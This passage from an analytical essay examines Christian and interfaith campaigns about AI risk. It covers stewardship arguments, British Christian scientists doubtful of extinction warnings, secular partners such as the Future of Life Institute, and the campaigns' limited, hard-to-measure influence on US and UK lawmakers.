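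A pastor can accept the duty of Ezekiel's watchman without deciding whether God entrusted humanity with its own survival, because the watchman answers for the lives of his neighbours. The duty is limited, since the watchman has to warn the city but not defend it. The comparison is weakest on the evidence, because the watchman can see the army for himself, whereas a pastor depends on researchers who disagree about whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. The pastor would have to warn people of a serious possibility without claiming to know that it will happen.

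### Care for the natural world

Some campaigners connect AI with care for the earth. Kristine Torjesen signed the Rome statement as president of BioLogos, an organization for Christians interested in science. She cited the command to care for creation in Genesis 2:15 alongside love of neighbour. She argued that AI could help to overcome major environmental and health problems or, if people use it carelessly, make them worse, a concern that goes beyond the electricity and water that data centres use.

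The Rome statement includes an "ecological" dimension of human dignity, in a passage that Patheos quotes. The signers also repeated Pope Francis's requirement that technology take account of the "complex reality of our ecosystem". A rabbi from the Jewish Earth Alliance, an environmental group, signed the November letter, although the letter is about children, workers and the powers of states.

In July 2026 more than 200 people, including 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organizations, met to discuss AI and nuclear weapons at Borgo Laudato Si', the Vatican's ecological centre at Castel Gandolfo. The meeting was not a church campaign, but it provided the closest link between creation care and human catastrophe. Aleteia (2026) reports that the participants, who included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, endorsed a declaration called "Humanity at the Threshold".

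### Christians who doubt the extinction warnings

In September 2026 Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* asked British Christians, most of them scientists, about the warnings over AI. A researcher at Anthropic had just estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade.

Gavin Merrifield, who leads the group Christians in Science, was suspicious of AI companies that became cautious just as their investments began to look shaky. This is a good reason to discount what the companies say about themselves, but not to discount the people outside them who, as Merrifield pointed out, had been urging caution for years. He also accepted that AI "potentially endangers much".

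John Wyatt, a research scientist, thought talk of extinction "seems overblown" but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially if malicious people used them. Hospitals, banks and food suppliers depend on such systems, so damage that was wide and lasting enough could become a civilizational catastrophe.

David Watts, a biophysicist, argued that machines could replace humanity only by using robots, which need electricity, while humans lived without it for millennia. But far fewer people were alive then, and most people today depend on electric power for their food and water. Watts also expected rival superintelligent factions to destroy one another, but their fighting could harm the people living among them. He called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth based on a materialist view of the world. But Christians who think no machine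 can have a soul can still fear one that is good at breaking into computers.

David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister at Durham University, compared AI to the Tower of Babel, as Pope Leo had. He saw hype both from companies promising utopia and from politicians and journalists who fear Armageddon. He concluded that people should "tread carefully". None of those interviewed thought Christians should simply reject AI.

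In *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (The Christian Post, 2026), the American minister Joseph Mattera argues from stewardship that humans manage creation but are not sovereign over it, so no company, government or AI has the moral authority to decide whether the human race should continue. This is the most direct use of stewardship against human extinction in these appeals and articles, although Mattera does not expect extinction to happen. He thinks God will intervene, as he did at Babel, and cites Jesus's words in Matthew 24 that God will cut short a time of disaster because otherwise nobody would survive.

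Like the creed, that verse promises only that some people will live. Mattera accepts that humans can cause "enormous devastation" and mentions nuclear weapons, so his confidence in God should not make him much less careful about AI. Christians who expect a disaster short of extinction can also skip the hardest step in the argument from stewardship, which is proving that God's trust covers the survival of the species. A catastrophe that kills many people and ruins much of the earth would plainly violate a steward's duties either way.

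### What has changed since the climate campaign

The AI campaigns have support from leaders whom the climate campaign never won over. The National Association of Evangelicals kept its distance from the Evangelical Climate Initiative, but its current president has signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, the Rome statement and the letter to Congress. These signatures do not amount to a board vote, though the association has also publicized and praised the Rome summit.

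Prominent conservatives have joined too. Mat Staver, founder of the legal group Liberty Counsel, signed the November letter. *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead* (Ethics and Public Policy Center, 2025) announced that the two men, both conservative Catholics, had signed in Rome. Anderson also joined Kevin Roberts of the Heritage Foundation and the Southern Baptist Albert Mohler in a statement on protecting the family from technology, according to *God, Humanity and AI* (Jones, 2025). Some successors of James Dobson and the other religious-right leaders who led the opposition on climate are asking for regulation of AI.

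The secular partners are more closely involved than the foundations that paid for the climate campaign. The Future of Life Institute hosts the letter to Trump on its website, and its representatives gave the letter to journalists. It also pays for a programme, run by the Institute for Security and Technology and the group AI and Faith, to train pastors and imams to discuss AI. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, helped to coordinate a declaration of 34 principles on AI, dated 4 March (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Dawn reported that the declaration's supporters included faith groups, labour unions and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser.

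This involvement leaves the campaigns open to the old charge that outsiders are using the churches. Deaton has said openly that atheists help fund his foundation because they want AI models that are neutral about faith. Hewlett's support for Planned Parenthood offended evangelicals, but the Future of Life Institute's work on dangerous technology probably will not. It matters more whether the campaigners would keep going if the institute stopped helping.

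AI companies have also sought out religious leaders. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Anthropic has been the most active, and that religious and ethics leaders helped with the document that sets out how its chatbot Claude should behave. This gives clergy a chance to influence a product directly, but it may also make them slower to ask governments to restrain a company that consults them.

The politics also differ from those of the climate campaign, which asked Republicans to support a policy that most of their party came to oppose. Christians who want to restrain AI can appeal to one part of the Republican coalition against another. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in May that more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, had asked the president to test and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. The prevailing view in the White House at the time was that America would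 win the AI race by keeping regulation light. Energy companies and free-market groups helped turn Republicans against carbon limits, and AI companies and their investors could do the same with the proposed AI limits if these became expensive.

Unlike the climate statement, AI has also drawn interest from congregations without much prompting. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, told The Wall Street Journal that he preached on AI because his congregation of about 150 kept asking about it. In *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), Hutchinson says he hears more anxiety about AI than he has heard about anything else in roughly 50 years of preaching.

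But this concern does not always lead people to support the policies the campaigners want. Hutchinson connected AI with the end times in the Book of Revelation, and people who see it as a fulfilment of prophecy may feel less need to lobby against it. Michael Grayston, a Texas pastor and the "founding voice" of Faith Leaders for Secure AI, led a discussion at his church about teenagers who confide in chatbots. Mbah's *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* reports that American pastors are overwhelmingly worried about AI misreading the Bible. People can have all these concerns without having considered an AI takeover.

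The organizers are trying to use this interest. The programme for pastors and imams begins with evangelical churches in Southern California, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*. Faith Leaders for Secure AI offers an eight-week study course and sermon ideas, and planned a first online meeting for 23 June 2026. It tells pastors that joining commits them only to what they choose. That will make it easier to collect names, but the climate campaign had too few organized followers even though it collected many names.

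### Influence on lawmakers

Religious campaigners' best claim to influence is in the debate over state AI laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on such laws. Jones writes that a coalition including the National Association of Evangelicals and Mormon Women for Ethical Government wrote to Senate leaders against the moratorium, and the Senate removed it. But Bannon was also putting considerable pressure on senators, and the Institute for Family Studies had published a poll showing that Americans opposed it by three to one. Because 99 senators voted the same way, it is hard to argue that any one group made the difference. That December, after a second letter from the faith leaders, Congress also left preemption of state AI laws out of the defence bill, but President Trump then issued an executive order against those laws.

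Chow reports that Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies helps run a network of religious leaders, technologists and policy writers that meets every week. According to Chow, a working group of its members shaped the final text of Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions for children. Shaping a bill's wording is stronger evidence than sending a letter. However, this bill concerns children's use of chatbots, and helping to write a bill is not the same as getting it passed.

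Other claims of influence are unverified. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Chow that faith leaders have "a real impact" on members of Congress whose faith guides them, especially on the right. That is plausible, but his organization promotes faith leaders' letters, so it has an interest in saying so. Tim Schultz, who attended the Rome summit, said that in his experience multifaith statements have "a disproportionate influence", but he gave no example.

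There is less to report on superintelligence. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, noted in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* that a senior White House official had recently dismissed existential risk from AI. Public opinion was more favourable to a ban. In a poll that the institute released with its statement, 30% of American adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% said it should wait until it was shown to be safe and controllable. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also quotes Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. Tegmark seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported unregulated development, though some of the others may want a regulated race.

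In Britain, 70 parliamentarians from both houses have asked the prime minister to adopt a bill on superintelligence and lead efforts towards an international ban. Evangelicals Now reported the request but did not credit the churches with persuading the parliamentarians.
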